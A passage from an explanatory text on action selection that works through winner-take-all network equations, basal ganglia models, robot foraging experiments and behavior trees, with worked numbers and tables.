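A predator that heads between the two birds is closer to the second if the first flies off, but its route is longer, and the two effects nearly cancel out. If the birds leave after 5 steps on average, the predator succeeds about 21% of the time whether it runs straight at one bird or heads between them for 5 steps before choosing.

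The cliff is different, because the animal can move west without becoming less safe. But a controller can get the same benefit without combining every preference. Bryson found that her animal often had accidents while chasing mates, and fixed this by having the routine that picks its direction account for cliffs and other animals. Mating still had sole control, but the animal took a safer path.

Crabbe expected more from compromises between whole behaviors. An animal that needs both food and shelter could forage in an area that has both, even if there is more food elsewhere. A controller that first chooses to feed and then looks for the best food would miss that option.

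### Spreading activation and a separate selector

In the basal ganglia model, other parts of the brain work out the saliences, and a separate circuit compares them. In the activation network, the same links determine how useful an action is and make actions compete. If a designer adds a fourth way of eating, approaching food receives another input and may start to beat drinking, even though the animal is no hungrier. With a separate selector, the designer could add a way of eating without changing how strongly the other actions compete.

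The network's last step is a small arbiter that picks the most active module that can run. It worked correctly in the example, but the numbers it received were wrong, 3.55 for walking and 3.30 for drinking. The basal ganglia circuit would also favor walking if it received saliences in that order. Tyrrell's two main criticisms therefore concern the common currency, and a better arbiter would not resolve them. The drive model has an equally simple arbiter, but it scored about 25 times as much with better-calibrated numbers.

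A central switch also has less of a wiring advantage over this network than over mutual inhibition, because two modules in the network need a link only if one can create or destroy a condition that the other needs. In the example, drinking has no link to eating.

Maes's network differs most clearly from the extended basal ganglia model in what happens after an action is selected. In the basal ganglia model, selecting an action increases its salience through the thalamus, which helps the animal continue it. In the network, running a module removes its activation, so persistence depends on the activation left in the rest of the sequence. This helps an agent move from walking to eating, but doesn't help it keep eating after the first bite.

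Maes's second network makes her design more like the basal ganglia model. She added it partly because no single module can detect when the whole network is deadlocked or repeating the same actions without progress. The second network changes how readily the first one acts and how long it persists, much as dopamine does in the basal ganglia model, but it doesn't choose actions itself.

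## Winner-take-all networks

Unlike Maes's network, a winner-take-all network receives saliences that other parts of the agent have already calculated. Each unit represents an action, excites itself and inhibits the other units until, with suitable settings, only one stays active. The network can therefore select one action cleanly and keep it selected without an arbiter. Two units are enough to demonstrate how this works.

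### Two competing units

Let a₁ be the activity of a unit for eating and a₂ the activity of a unit for drinking. Their inputs are hunger, I₁, and thirst, I₂. Each unit excites itself with strength s and inhibits the other with strength w:

τa₁′ = −a₁ + sa₁ − wa₂ + I₁

τa₂′ = −a₂ + sa₂ − wa₁ + I₂

The first term on the right is a leak that makes activity fade, and the time constant τ sets how fast activity changes. Activity cannot fall below zero. The self-excitation s must be less than 1, or it would outweigh the leak and a lone unit's activity would grow without limit.

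While both units are active, subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to the lead, d = a₁ − a₂:

τd′ = (s + w − 1)d + I₁ − I₂

If w is less than 1 − s, the bracket is negative. The lead then settles at a fixed size, and both units can stay active. If w is greater than 1 − s, the bracket is positive and the lead grows. The stronger unit suppresses the weaker one, which then inhibits the stronger one less, and this continues until the weaker unit becomes inactive. Both units can stay active only if they are perfectly balanced, and even the slightest disturbance upsets that balance.

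Now suppose eating has won. With a₂ at zero, the first equation settles at a₁ = I₁/(1 − s). The net input to the drinking unit is I₂ − wa₁, so that unit stays silent until

I₂ > wI₁/(1 − s)

With w = 1.2 and s = 0.2, the factor w/(1 − s) is 1.5, so the challenger needs 50% more input than the winner. A hunger of 0.60 keeps the eating unit at 0.75, which inhibits the drinking unit by 0.90. A thirst of 0.89 has no effect. At 0.91, the drinking unit becomes active, the eating unit's lead shrinks and reverses, and drinking takes over completely.

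The margin is a fixed fraction of the current need, as in Ludlow's animal model. If the circuit settles quickly between steps, the agent from the first example takes eight bites and then fifteen sips, although its wiring contains no explicit rule about when to switch.

### Blending, clean selection and lock-in

The factor w/(1 − s) determines how the network behaves. Here hunger is 0.60 and thirst is 0.50, and eating was already under way:

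| s | w | w/(1 − s) | Eating unit | Drinking unit | Thirst at which drinking takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | no sudden takeover |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.40 |

In the first network, the drinking unit is active whenever thirst exceeds 0.30, and the eating unit stays active until thirst exceeds 1.20. Between those levels the network blends the two actions by sending both commands at once, so it fails the requirement that losers must not distort the winner's action. It also has no persistence, because each pair of inputs leads to the same result whatever the agent was doing before.

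The second network selects cleanly and persists moderately, while the third is close to lock-in. If no salience can exceed 1, nothing can interrupt the meal until hunger drops below 0.25. In the example with bites and sips, the agent's first meal lasts as long as it did with a fixed margin of 0.60.

Persistence depends on the ratio w/(1 − s), but the speed of a decision depends on the sum s + w − 1. A network with s and w both at 0.6 also requires a 50% lead from a challenger, but it takes twice as long to choose as the network with s = 0.2 and w = 1.2. A designer can therefore adjust the two properties separately.

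The inhibition can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Redgrave and colleagues point out that tuning the links can give some actions precedence over others. Suppose s is 0.2, eating inhibits escape with a strength of 0.6, and escape inhibits eating with a strength of 1.2. A threat then interrupts a meal once the threat's salience exceeds 75% of hunger's, while hunger's salience has to exceed 150% of the threat's to end an escape. Selection is still clean because the product of the two inhibitory strengths (0.72) is greater than (1 − s)² (0.64). With these strengths, the hawk from the first example would interrupt the agent's third bite at once, but the harmless shadow would also interrupt it.

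### From brain theory to artificial animals

Stephen Grossberg proved the first rigorous results about such circuits in 1973. Grossberg (2013), in *Recurrent neural networks*, reviews them. In these networks each population of neurons excites itself and inhibits all the others, its activity has an upper limit, and the outcome after the inputs stop depends on how the feedback grows with activity:

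- If feedback is proportional to activity, the network can store any pattern, but it amplifies noise as strongly as real inputs.
- If feedback grows more slowly than activity, the differences between populations disappear.
- If feedback grows faster than activity, the population with the initial lead silences the rest.

Feedback that grows faster than linearly with activity produces a winner because it widens the lead of the most active population. For example, if two populations have activities of 0.3 and 0.2 and feedback equals the square of activity, they receive 0.09 and 0.04, so a lead of 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4. Biological feedback has to level off eventually, which gives an S-shaped curve. The network then suppresses every activity below a threshold and can store several above it.

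Grossberg also describes a remedy for lock-in. If the links that carry a unit's feedback weaken with use, the winner gradually loses that feedback and the network stops choosing it repeatedly. This could let an animal abandon a fruitless search.

Shun-ichi Amari and Michael Arbib analyzed related networks in 1977, and in 1985 Christof Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed that such a network directs visual attention to the most conspicuous place in a scene. *An investigation of two mediation strategies suitable for behavioural control* (Snaith and Holland, 1990) applied the idea to whole behaviors in animals and "animats" (artificial animals). It compared a network of mutually inhibiting behaviors with a specialized central selector. This comparison is the source of Redgrave and colleagues' argument that a central switch needs fewer connections.

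### One shared inhibitory unit

A central switch saves the most connections when the alternative is a network in which every competitor inhibits every other one directly. In *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits*, Rutishauser, Douglas and Slotine (2011) analysed an arrangement that needs fewer connections and resembles the wiring of the cortex. All the competing units excite a single inhibitory unit, which inhibits all of them. Each competitor needs two connections, one to the inhibitory unit and one back, which is as few as with a central switch. The inhibitory unit only passes on the total excitation it receives, so it does not choose the winner.

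The mathematics of this circuit is nearly the same as that of the two-unit network. Let α be each unit's self-excitation and β the combined strength of the path through the inhibitory unit. Leaving aside firing thresholds, each competitor receives inhibition of β(a₁ + a₂), part of which comes from its own activity. The effective self-excitation is therefore α − β and the effective mutual inhibition is β. The condition w > 1 − s becomes β > 1 − α + β, which simplifies to α > 1. Only one unit stays active above this boundary, while the losers also stay partly active below it. Rutishauser and colleagues found the same boundary by a different method.

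In one example, with β at 0.9, the network selects a single winner and remains stable for α between 1 and about 1.89. In the simplified version, a challenger needs 29% more input than the winner at α = 1.2 and 125% more at α = 1.5. At α = 1.8 it needs nine times the winner's input, so a mathematically stable network can still be useless for an animal that has to react to a predator. Adding competitors doesn't change the stability conditions, but very strong inhibition made the simulated networks oscillate.

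The shared unit makes it harder to prove that a network settles, because many such proofs assume symmetric links, in which any two units have the same effect on each other. An excitatory neuron and an inhibitory one can't satisfy this, since their effects have opposite signs. *Competition, stability, and functionality in excitatory-inhibitory neural circuits* (Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each neuron its own quantity to minimize, instead of looking for a single quantity that the whole network minimizes.

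Applied to the two-unit network, their formula gives the eating unit a cost of

½(1 − s)a₁² + wa₁a₂ − I₁a₁

which is lowest at a₁ = (I₁ − wa₂)/(1 − s), or at zero if that value is negative. A resting state is a Nash equilibrium, the game theorist's term for a situation in which no player gains by changing its action alone. With the eating unit at 0.75, the drinking unit's cost is lowest at zero for any thirst up to 0.90, so winning and persisting are both equilibria of the same game. Betteti and colleagues also show how such circuits can distinguish between inputs with arbitrary precision, and suggest that stacking them in columns sharpens small differences. This would help with close contests, although their examples concern sensory processing, not the choice between actions.

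### Close contests and noise

A network that needs time to settle needs more of it when the inputs are similar. If both units start at zero, with s = 0.2, w = 1.2 and a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the equations give these decision times:

| Hunger | Thirst | Time until the drinking unit falls silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 29 ms |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 80 ms |
| 0.60 | 0.599 | 137 ms |

The lead grows exponentially, driven at first by the input difference I₁ − I₂. Making this difference ten times smaller therefore adds about 58 milliseconds to the decision time rather than multiplying it by ten. If the inputs are exactly equal, there is no lead to grow, so the network never selects a winner.

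*Winner-Take-All Computation in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network of randomly firing neurons that uses noise to break ties. While two or more output neurons are firing, two inhibitory neurons also fire, and each firing output drops out with a probability of one half. With two tied outputs, each round has a one-half chance of leaving exactly one. Once only one output is firing, the inhibition decreases to a level that the winner's self-excitation can offset but that keeps the others silent. If every output drops out, the competition starts again.

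Noise sometimes makes the weaker option win. Suppose hunger is 0.60, thirst is 0.55, and noise alone typically shifts the lead by 0.1 in 10 milliseconds. The network in the table then chooses drinking about 13% of the time. Reducing w from 1.2 to 0.9 cuts these errors to less than 2%, because the lead grows more slowly and more of the noise averages out before the decision. Without noise, the same reduction would lengthen the decision from 43 to 86 milliseconds. It also lowers the lead a challenger needs from 50% to 12.5%.

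At w = 1 − s, the bracket in the equation for the lead disappears, and the network adds up the difference between its inputs over time. In a paper in *Modeling Natural Action Selection* (Bryson, Prescott and Seth, 2005), Rafal Bogacz and colleagues showed that this setting is optimal in a model by Marius Usher and James McClelland, where two populations of neurons collect noisy evidence for two alternatives. When the mutual inhibition equals the leak, the simplified model carries out the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical procedure that reaches a given accuracy in the shortest average time.

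The model fits experiments in which monkeys watch moving dots and report which way some of the dots drift. Neurons that respond to motion fire so irregularly that their activity at any one moment is a poor guide to the direction. Other neurons, which help control eye movements, appear to add up these signals, and after about half a second their activity predicts the right answer much better.

However, the best setting for judging dots has no persistence, since w/(1 − s) is then 1. This does no harm in a task that ends with each answer, but stronger inhibition works better when switching takes time, as in the earlier simulations with travel times. Theorists call the two outcomes of such a network attractors, states that the network returns to after a small disturbance. They correspond to the two wells in the model of hungry and thirsty mice.

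### Taking a maximum and settling on one

Programmers often write winner-take-all selection as a single instruction that returns the option with the highest salience. This maximum has no memory, because its result depends only on the current numbers. A settling network starts from the state in which the last decision left it. If hunger stays at 0.60 while thirst slowly rises from 0.30 to 1.00 and falls again, the two methods switch at different points:

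| | Maximum | Network with s = 0.2, w = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to drinking when thirst rises above | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Switches back to eating when thirst falls below | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When thirst is between 0.40 and 0.90, predicting what the network will do requires knowing both its current inputs and what it was doing before.

The network's choice also depends on how long a signal lasts. Suppose the agent is eating with a hunger of 0.60, and its thirst signal jumps from 0.50 to 1.00 and back. A rule that always picks the largest signal switches to drinking and then back to eating, however short the jump. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the network goes back to eating after a jump of 30 milliseconds but switches to drinking after one of 50 milliseconds. It therefore filters out brief errors in its inputs but responds more slowly to real changes.

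Resetting both activities to zero before each choice removes the memory, so the noise-free network always selects the larger input. A program can imitate the memory by storing the last winner, multiplying its salience by 1.5 and then taking the maximum, which produces the same switching points as the table.

The term "winner-take-all" is used both for networks that settle on a winner and for rules that simply pick the highest value. Girard and colleagues compared a robot's basal ganglia model with a "winner-takes-all" rule that picked the highest motivation. An advantage over such a rule may come from persistence alone, so it is little evidence of how the model would do against a network that settles.

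The two-unit network stores its choice only while its inputs last. If hunger and thirst both disappear, its activities fade within tens of milliseconds. Rutishauser and colleagues describe a stronger form of memory, in which two winner-take-all networks excite each other and keep a winner active without any input. A third network can move this activity to a new winner, but only when an external signal arrives while the right unit is active. The same signal can have different effects depending on which unit is active, which would let an agent follow a sequence of steps without a continuous reminder of its goal.

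### Mutual inhibition in the basal ganglia

Jeff Wickens and Jonathan Mink had proposed that neurons inside the basal ganglia compete by inhibiting each other. In 1999 Redgrave and colleagues found the proposal attractive, but noted that nobody had yet identified the connections responsible. The evidence was functional, in that researchers had seen activity in one place surrounded by inhibition in the striatum, the output nuclei and their targets. Mutually inhibiting circuits produce this pattern.

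The striatum is the main candidate for a winner-take-all network in the basal ganglia, since about 95% of its cells are projection neurons, which send signals out of the striatum and can also inhibit one another. Inhibitory neurons cannot excite themselves, so within the striatum the self-excitation s is zero, and the two-unit equations require an inhibition strength w greater than 1. Any self-excitation must come from outside, for example through the thalamic loop. If that loop contributed an s of 0.5, a w of just over 0.5 would be enough. Local inhibition too weak to select an action alone could therefore still select one as part of the loop.

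Recent work doesn't show that the inhibition reaches either level. In *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* (2025), researchers suppressed one of the two groups of projection neurons, and some other striatal neurons became more active. Release from local inhibition would explain this, but so would changes in input from the cortex and elsewhere, and the paper doesn't rule out either. The model in *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model* (2025) includes inhibition between its competing neurons, which is stronger from D2 to D1 neurons than in the other direction. This inhibition was built into the model, so the model's success in learning to select actions is at most indirect evidence for it.

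Projection neurons can compete without inhibiting one another, because the cortex also excites fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit the projection neurons. *Role of fast-spiking interneurons in modulating across-trial variability and within-trial correlations* (2026) reports that these interneurons make up only 1% of striatal cells, but that each contacts more than 60% of the projection neurons within its reach. Their inhibition is feedforward, so it depends on the incoming signals and not on which projection neurons are winning. Strong input for one action can therefore suppress others before any projection neurons have won.

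The subthalamic nucleus does similar work through the shared excitation that helps to block every action. In a simplified version, each action's own salience releases it, and a fraction b of the total salience blocks it. The net release of eating is then

I₁ − b(I₁ + I₂) = (1 − b)I₁ − bI₂

Thirst makes eating less likely to be selected, although no connection runs specifically from the drinking channel to the eating channel. Grossberg's feedforward networks use the same principle: each input excites its own cell and inhibits all the others.

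With b at 0.5, a hunger of 0.60 and a thirst of 0.50 give eating a release of 0.05 and drinking −0.05, so the circuit permits only eating. It computes this in a single pass, with no settling time. But the release is only half of eating's lead over drinking, so a narrower lead produces a weaker action, whereas the two-unit network drives the eating unit to 0.75 however narrow its lead. The 2001 basal ganglia circuit also produces weaker actions in close contests. A fixed b also fails when more actions compete. At 0.5, adding a third action with a salience of 0.20 would block all three. The external pallidum prevents this in the 2001 circuit.

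Feedforward competition also provides no persistence, so the basal ganglia model needs the thalamic loop for that. To match the full model at its most persistent, a two-unit network with s = 0.2 would need a w of about 1.41.

Mutual inhibition suppresses the losing units themselves. When hunger is 0.60 and eating has won, the drinking unit's activity is zero whether thirst is 0.10 or 0.89, so the units' activities alone don't show how close drinking is to taking over. The 2001 circuit blocks a losing action's route to the muscles but leaves its salience unchanged, so other parts of the brain could still use the salience, perhaps to prepare the next action before the current one ends.

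## Robots that test basal ganglia selection against alternatives

In *A basal ganglia inspired model of action selection*, Girard, Cuzin and colleagues (2003) tested whether an agent that selects actions with the basal ganglia model can stay alive. Simulated contests show only which action the model selects. They used a small wheeled robot made from a Lego Mindstorms kit and controlled it with either the 2001 circuit and its thalamic loop or a memoryless winner-take-all rule that picked the action with the highest salience at each moment.

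### The Lego robot's two stores

The robot drove around a walled arena of 2 by 1.6 meters, covered with 20 square tiles. Sixteen were plain gray. Two darkened toward the center and marked places to feed, and two brightened toward the center and marked places to digest. The robot had two bumpers and two light sensors pointed at the floor, so it could find a feeding or digesting tile only by driving onto it.

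A program tracked the robot's stores of potential energy and usable energy, each holding up to 255 units. The robot gained potential energy by eating on a dark tile, and turned it into usable energy by digesting on a bright tile. Both processes ran at 7 units per second at the center of a tile, so filling an empty store took about 36 seconds. The robot used 0.5 units of energy per second, or half as much while resting, and "died" when its usable energy reached zero. It started with a full store of usable energy and half a store of potential energy. Without eating or digesting, it would have lasted less than nine minutes.

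The saliences depended on energy E and potential energy F, both scaled from 0 to 1, and on the darkness D and brightness B of the floor. In the formulas below, K is the number of bumpers pressed and p is the feedback each action receives from the thalamic loop.

| Action | Winner-take-all robot | Basal ganglia robot |
|---|---|---|
| Wander | 0.5(1 − F) + 0.7(1 − E) − K | 0.8(1 − F) + 0.9(1 − E) − K |
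| Avoid obstacle | 3K | 2K + 0.5p |
| Eat | 3D(1 − F) − 2B − K | the same + 0.4p |
| Digest | 3B(1 − E)√(1 − (1 − F)²) − 2D − K | the same + 0.5p |
| Rest | 0.1 − K | 0.6p − K |

The formula for eating multiplies the need for food by the darkness of the floor, so hunger alone does not make a robot stop and eat on a gray tile. Girard and colleagues chose multiplication partly because the feedback could otherwise keep a robot that started to eat where there was no food in place until it died.

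Under the winner-take-all rule, a robot eating at the center of a dark tile with an energy of 0.80 switches to wandering when its store of potential energy is 94% full. Halfway to the center, where D is 0.5, it switches at 86%. If p is 0.5, the basal ganglia robot keeps eating in both places until the store is full. It then stays for about 11 more seconds, until its energy has dropped to 0.78 and wandering has the higher salience.

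The 2001 circuit can release several actions at once, but Girard and colleagues disabled this feature. Both robots always performed exactly one action at a time, and the basal ganglia robot performed the least inhibited one. Their comparison therefore tests which action each method selects, but not how cleanly it suppresses the other actions.

### Longer bouts and fuller stores

In the first experiment, the robots could wander, avoid obstacles, eat and digest. Another experiment added resting. All 30 runs in these two experiments lasted more than an hour, which was the researchers' criterion for success, so the methods differed only in how the robots behaved along the way. The table gives medians:

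| | Basal ganglia, no rest | Winner-take-all, no rest | Basal ganglia, with rest | Winner-take-all, with rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 9 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Length of eating bouts | 17 s | 10 s | 21 s | 11 s |
| Length of digesting bouts | 15 s | 10 s | 20 s | 10 s |
| Length of resting bouts | – | – | 119 s | 33 s |
| Eating bouts per hour | 29 | 41 | 27 | 52 |
| Digesting bouts per hour | 50 | 52 | 45 | 74 |
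| Wandering bouts per hour | 273 | 434 | 195 | 427 |
| Energy | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Potential energy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Full stores eaten per hour | 8.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Girard and colleagues give the bout lengths without a unit. For the table, the lengths were converted to seconds on the assumption that they are control cycles and using the robot's rate of 14.5 cycles per second. Under this assumption, the bouts in the resting experiment add up to about one hour of activity in each hour.

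Without the option to rest, the winner-take-all robot made up for its short meals by eating more often. The median levels of both stores were similar in the two robots. The basal ganglia robot kept its potential energy above 95% for 25% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the winner-take-all robot, but it gained little from this. When both its stores were nearly full, it still had to choose one of four actions it didn't need.

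Resting gave it something useful to do at those times. Both robots rested about equally often, but the basal ganglia robot's rests lasted more than three times as long. It used less energy, so it needed about 18% less food. It also kept its potential energy above 95% for more than 45% of the time.

The salience formulas help explain the longer rests. If potential energy is full, the winner-take-all robot stops resting when its energy drops below 86%. If p is 0.5, the basal ganglia robot keeps resting until its energy drops to 67%. This may also be why its median energy was 0.02 lower in this experiment, a difference of only about ten seconds of activity. But a robot dies when it runs out of energy, and the basal ganglia robot had to reach a bright tile before it could use its larger reserves of potential energy.

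A separate experiment added grooming, which had no effect on either store but competed with eating when the robot was both dirty and hungry. The winner-take-all robot switched back and forth between eating and grooming. Girard and colleagues could make the basal ganglia robot's bouts longer or shorter by changing its feedback weights. They illustrate this with example traces, but report neither the number of runs nor a statistical test.

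The winner-take-all robot often drove past the center of a tile before it stopped, because its computer and body exchanged messages too slowly. The basal ganglia robot usually stopped closer to the center, where it could eat or digest faster. As it drove onto the tile, the salience of eating or digesting rose slightly. The same feedback that keeps an action going began to amplify this rise, so the robot was ready to switch sooner.

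### What the Lego comparison leaves open

The small number of runs makes the estimates imprecise, but some of the differences are too consistent to be chance. In the resting experiment, the basal ganglia robot had higher median potential energy in each of its five runs than the other robot had in any of its six.

The weights are a bigger concern. Girard and colleagues set them by hand for each robot, aiming for values close to the best, and the two sets differed in more than the feedback. For example, the basal ganglia robot gave wandering more weight. That difference alone would have shortened its meals, so it can't explain why they were longer. But the researchers also chose how strongly feedback supported each action, and they gave resting the largest weight, so the length of the rests depends partly on their choice.

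The comparison also lacks a robot that combines the simple winner-take-all rule with persistence. Girard and colleagues concede that a feedback loop could add persistence to this rule, but argue that it would then need a control mechanism to prevent overload, like the one in the basal ganglia model. This is true of feedback that can build on itself, but not of a fixed bonus. Adding 0.2 to the salience of eating while the robot eats would also have kept it on the dark tile until its store was full. The study therefore supports persistence more than it supports the basal ganglia circuit.

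A later study, *Where neuroscience and dynamic system theory meet autonomous robotics* (Girard, Tabareau and colleagues, 2008), used a different baseline, a simple if-then-else rule. The researchers redesigned the basal ganglia model so that they could prove it was stable, and added connections that earlier models had usually left out. In a standard survival task, their robot dithered less and used less energy than one that followed the rule. Such a rule tests conditions in a set order, so it is closer to Brooks's fixed priorities than to a comparison of saliences. It dithers if its conditions have no margin or latch, so the strength of this result depends on how carefully the researchers wrote the rule.

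The proof uses contraction theory, which studies systems whose possible paths all converge over time. Convergence makes a circuit predictable, but it also limits the circuit's memory, because under constant inputs the circuit ends in the same state wherever it started. A contracting circuit therefore can't persist in the way the two-unit network does, and would need another means, such as responding slowly or receiving inputs that depend on the current action.

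*Adaptive motivation in a biomimetic action selection mechanism* addresses the problem of fixed, hand-set needs with a basal ganglia selector whose motivations adapt to the density of resources. The robot behaved more economically when conditions allowed, without reducing its chances of survival. But the resources it had adapted to earlier strongly affected how it later chose between a common resource and a rare one, so an adaptive selector can carry a bias from one environment into the next.

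### When every action has strong support

The Lego robots performed one action at a time at full strength, which hid the circuit's trouble choosing between closely matched actions. In 2006, Prescott and colleagues let the circuit partially release actions in their experiments with a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 6 centimeters across with a gripper. The robot collected small cylinders, which stood for food, and carried them to lit corners of its arena. Its five actions were looking for a cylinder, picking it up, looking for a wall, following the wall and putting the cylinder down.

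Under normal conditions, the robot foraged successfully. In five five-minute trials, 84.4% of the contests between actions ended with one action fully released and the others blocked. In 10.1%, the robot persisted with an action after a competing action had become more salient.

Prescott and colleagues then added 0.4 to every salience. A rule that picks the highest number would make the same choices, because the order doesn't change. The basal ganglia robot slowed down, mixed its actions and began to switch rapidly between them. It drove up to a cylinder, backed away as if to lower its arm, and then drove forward again and pushed the cylinder along the floor. On average, it started looking for a cylinder more than 14 times in each two-minute trial, and started picking one up more than 14 times. It didn't carry a cylinder to a corner in any of the five trials.

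The trouble begins when the robot backs away to make room for its arm, because it can then no longer detect the cylinder. With hunger at 0.5 and no fear, the formulas give these saliences:

| | Pick up | Look for a cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder in view | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Cylinder out of view | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Out of view, with busy signal | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| The same, with 0.4 added to both | 1.46 | 0.87 |

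The busy signal is an extra input that supports an action until it is complete. Normally it keeps the robot picking up the cylinder. But the model's units have a maximum output of 1, so adding 0.4 to both saliences narrows the effective lead from more than 0.5 to less than 0.15. The circuit then releases both actions, which weakens the thalamic feedback to picking up. The timer that runs the pickup movement depends on this feedback, so it resets and the busy signal stops. The robot goes back to looking for a cylinder, finds the same one and repeats the cycle.

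Prescott and colleagues compare this breakdown to the behavior of animals in conflict. The comparison is suggestive, but they had added the busy signal and the timer to make the robot work, and neither was part of the brain model. A different way of timing the movement might have avoided the breakdown even with the same selector. Humphries and Gurney write in their review that the robot produced smooth sequences of behavior but also exposed gaps in the understanding of action selection.

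A programmer could instead lock the pickup movement so that no other action could run until it was complete. Prescott and colleagues prefer to raise the salience of the current action, because a competing action with much higher salience can then still interrupt it. They point to the computer problems on the 1997 Mars Pathfinder mission, which involved priority inversion, where a low-priority task holds a lock that a high-priority task needs.

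A selector can also look successful because its actions hardly compete. In *A Spiking Neural Architecture for Coordinating Arm and Locomotor Control*, Steffen, DeWolf and colleagues (2026) used a spiking-neuron model of the basal ganglia to switch a simulated humanoid robot between walking and drawing. The robot walked, drew the digit 8, pulled its arm back and walked again. The circuit released the right controller each time, but a prepared schedule of commands had already set which action should have the higher value. The researchers also fixed the robot's pelvis in place while it drew, because the controller could not yet keep the robot balanced. They did not test another selector, so the study shows that the circuit can direct two complex controllers, but not that it does so better than a simple switch.

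### A learned controller among reflexes

People had designed every action of the Lego and Khepera robots. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, tested what happens when one of the competing controllers is a neural network that develops its own behavior. The study used the same basal ganglia model as the Khepera robot, which Montes-Gonzalez had also worked on.

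Two simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots that universities use for teaching, had to find a patch of food in an arena one meter square. They could detect the food only when they were on top of it. Each robot could send a simple signal, and the other robot could tell which direction it came from. A genetic algorithm scored each pair of robots by the fraction of a one-minute episode that they spent on the food. Sending signals or approaching the other robot did not count toward the score.

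In one set of runs, a recurrent network controlled each robot directly. Its memory let earlier inputs affect later actions. In the others, the network was a channel in the basal ganglia selector and sent it a bid for control, competing with one channel for exploring and another for avoiding obstacles. Each channel's salience was a weighted sum of the network's bid, nearby obstacles, fear and hunger. The selector summed the commands of all the channels it released, so it could blend actions.

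Each run lasted 150 generations, with 48 candidate controllers in each. Montes-Gonzalez then tested the best controller from each run in 100 new episodes:

| Controller | Runs | Fraction of time on food | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a compass that points to the food | 1 | 0.928 | 56 |
| Network alone | 3 | 0.587 | 35 |
| Selector with evolved weights | 3 | 0.362 | 22 |
| Selector with hand-set weights and an eating reflex | 1 | 0.336 | 20 |
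| Selector with hand-set weights | 1 | 0.257 | 15 |

The network did much better without the selector. The three runs without it scored between 0.574 and 0.600, while the three with evolved selector weights scored between 0.356 and 0.369. Differences in communication can't explain the gap, because the three networks without the selector did about equally well even though two used the signal and one ignored it.

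The selector did provide persistence. When Montes-Gonzalez gave two channels equal support with some random noise, the selector switched between them twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that picked the larger value switched 500 times.

The avoidance reflex treated the other robot as an obstacle, although both robots needed to be on the same patch. With hand-set weights and no eating reflex, avoidance became active in 12% of the steps on the food when the other robot was near, and never when it was far. However, avoidance came before only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food. A larger problem seems to have been that the two reflexes took control in about a third of all steps, nearly always away from the food, where they interrupted the network's search. Adding a reflex to stop on the food raised the score but did not remove this interference.

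When the genetic algorithm could also adjust the selector, it weakened the influence of the reflexes in all three runs:

| Weight | Set by hand | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of obstacles on avoiding | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Effect of obstacles on the network | −0.3 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Effect of hunger on exploring | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |

Obstacles therefore triggered less avoidance and took less support away from the network, and hunger promoted exploring less. Dopamine changed less consistently, with a large shift in only one run. Even after these adjustments, the network was in control only 38% to 69% of the time, depending on the run.

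The evolved scores are probably not the best this design can achieve, because robots whose selector always gave the network control should do about as well as those with the network alone. The genetic algorithm started close to the hand-set weights, and 150 generations may not have been enough to move far from them. The single runs are also weak evidence for ranking the two hand-set versions. In a larger arena, three runs of the same network without any selector scored 0.229, 0.387 and 0.551, so chance in the evolutionary process can change scores a great deal.

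The experiment measures how much performance is lost by combining a learned controller with unsuitable reflexes more directly than it measures how well the basal ganglia model selects. No other selector was tested on the same three channels, and one that simply picked the channel with the highest value might have done just as badly or worse. Montes-Gonzalez suggests having the basal ganglia model choose between several learned controllers instead, which would be closer to the idea that the cortex proposes actions and the basal ganglia select among them.

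## Behavior trees and utility scores in games and robots

A behavior tree arranges an agent's controllers in branches and checks them from the top, many times a second, to find one that can run. Game developers devised the format to combine many simple actions into complex behavior, and roboticists adopted it later. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (Sprague and Ögren, 2023) lists Boston Dynamics, Nvidia and Google's Intrinsic among the companies whose software uses it. Other designers give each action a utility score, which is another name for its salience. People write the rules by hand in both methods, so it is easy to trace where persistence comes from and what happens without it.

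### A tree, tick by tick

The root of the tree sends out a signal, or tick, at regular intervals. Each node that receives a tick returns one of three values: success, failure, or running, which means that it needs more time. At the ends of the branches are actions, such as driving to a charger, and conditions, which test something and return success or failure at once. Two kinds of node direct the ticks to their children, from left to right:

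- A sequence moves on to the next child as long as each one succeeds. It stops at the first child that returns failure or running, and returns the same value.
- A fallback moves on as long as each child fails. It stops at the first child that returns success or running, and returns the same value.

Suppose a delivery robot has this tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence: "Battery below 20%?", then "Recharge"
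  - Sequence: "Pick up package", then "Carry it to the customer", then "Hand it over"

With the battery at 50%, the first tick reaches the battery condition, which returns failure. This makes the recharging sequence fail, so the fallback ticks the delivery sequence. The robot starts to pick up the package, and the value "running" travels back up to the root. Because each later tick starts at the root again, "Pick up package" must return success immediately once the package is on board, or the robot would try to pick it up again.

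If the battery drops below 20% on the way to the customer, the condition succeeds on the next tick and the robot turns toward the charger. "Recharge" returns running, so the fallback stops there. The delivery halts because its sequence no longer receives ticks, although nothing in its branch checks the battery. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from games, in which a character can break off a fight to find first aid when its health is low. Priorities are fixed, as in Brooks's subsumption architecture, but the designer can see their order in the tree.

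### A battery reading near the threshold

The robot moves one meter per tick and uses 0.05 percentage points of charge per meter. It is 30 meters from the charger when the battery falls to about 20%, and the sensor's readings are within half a percentage point of the true level.

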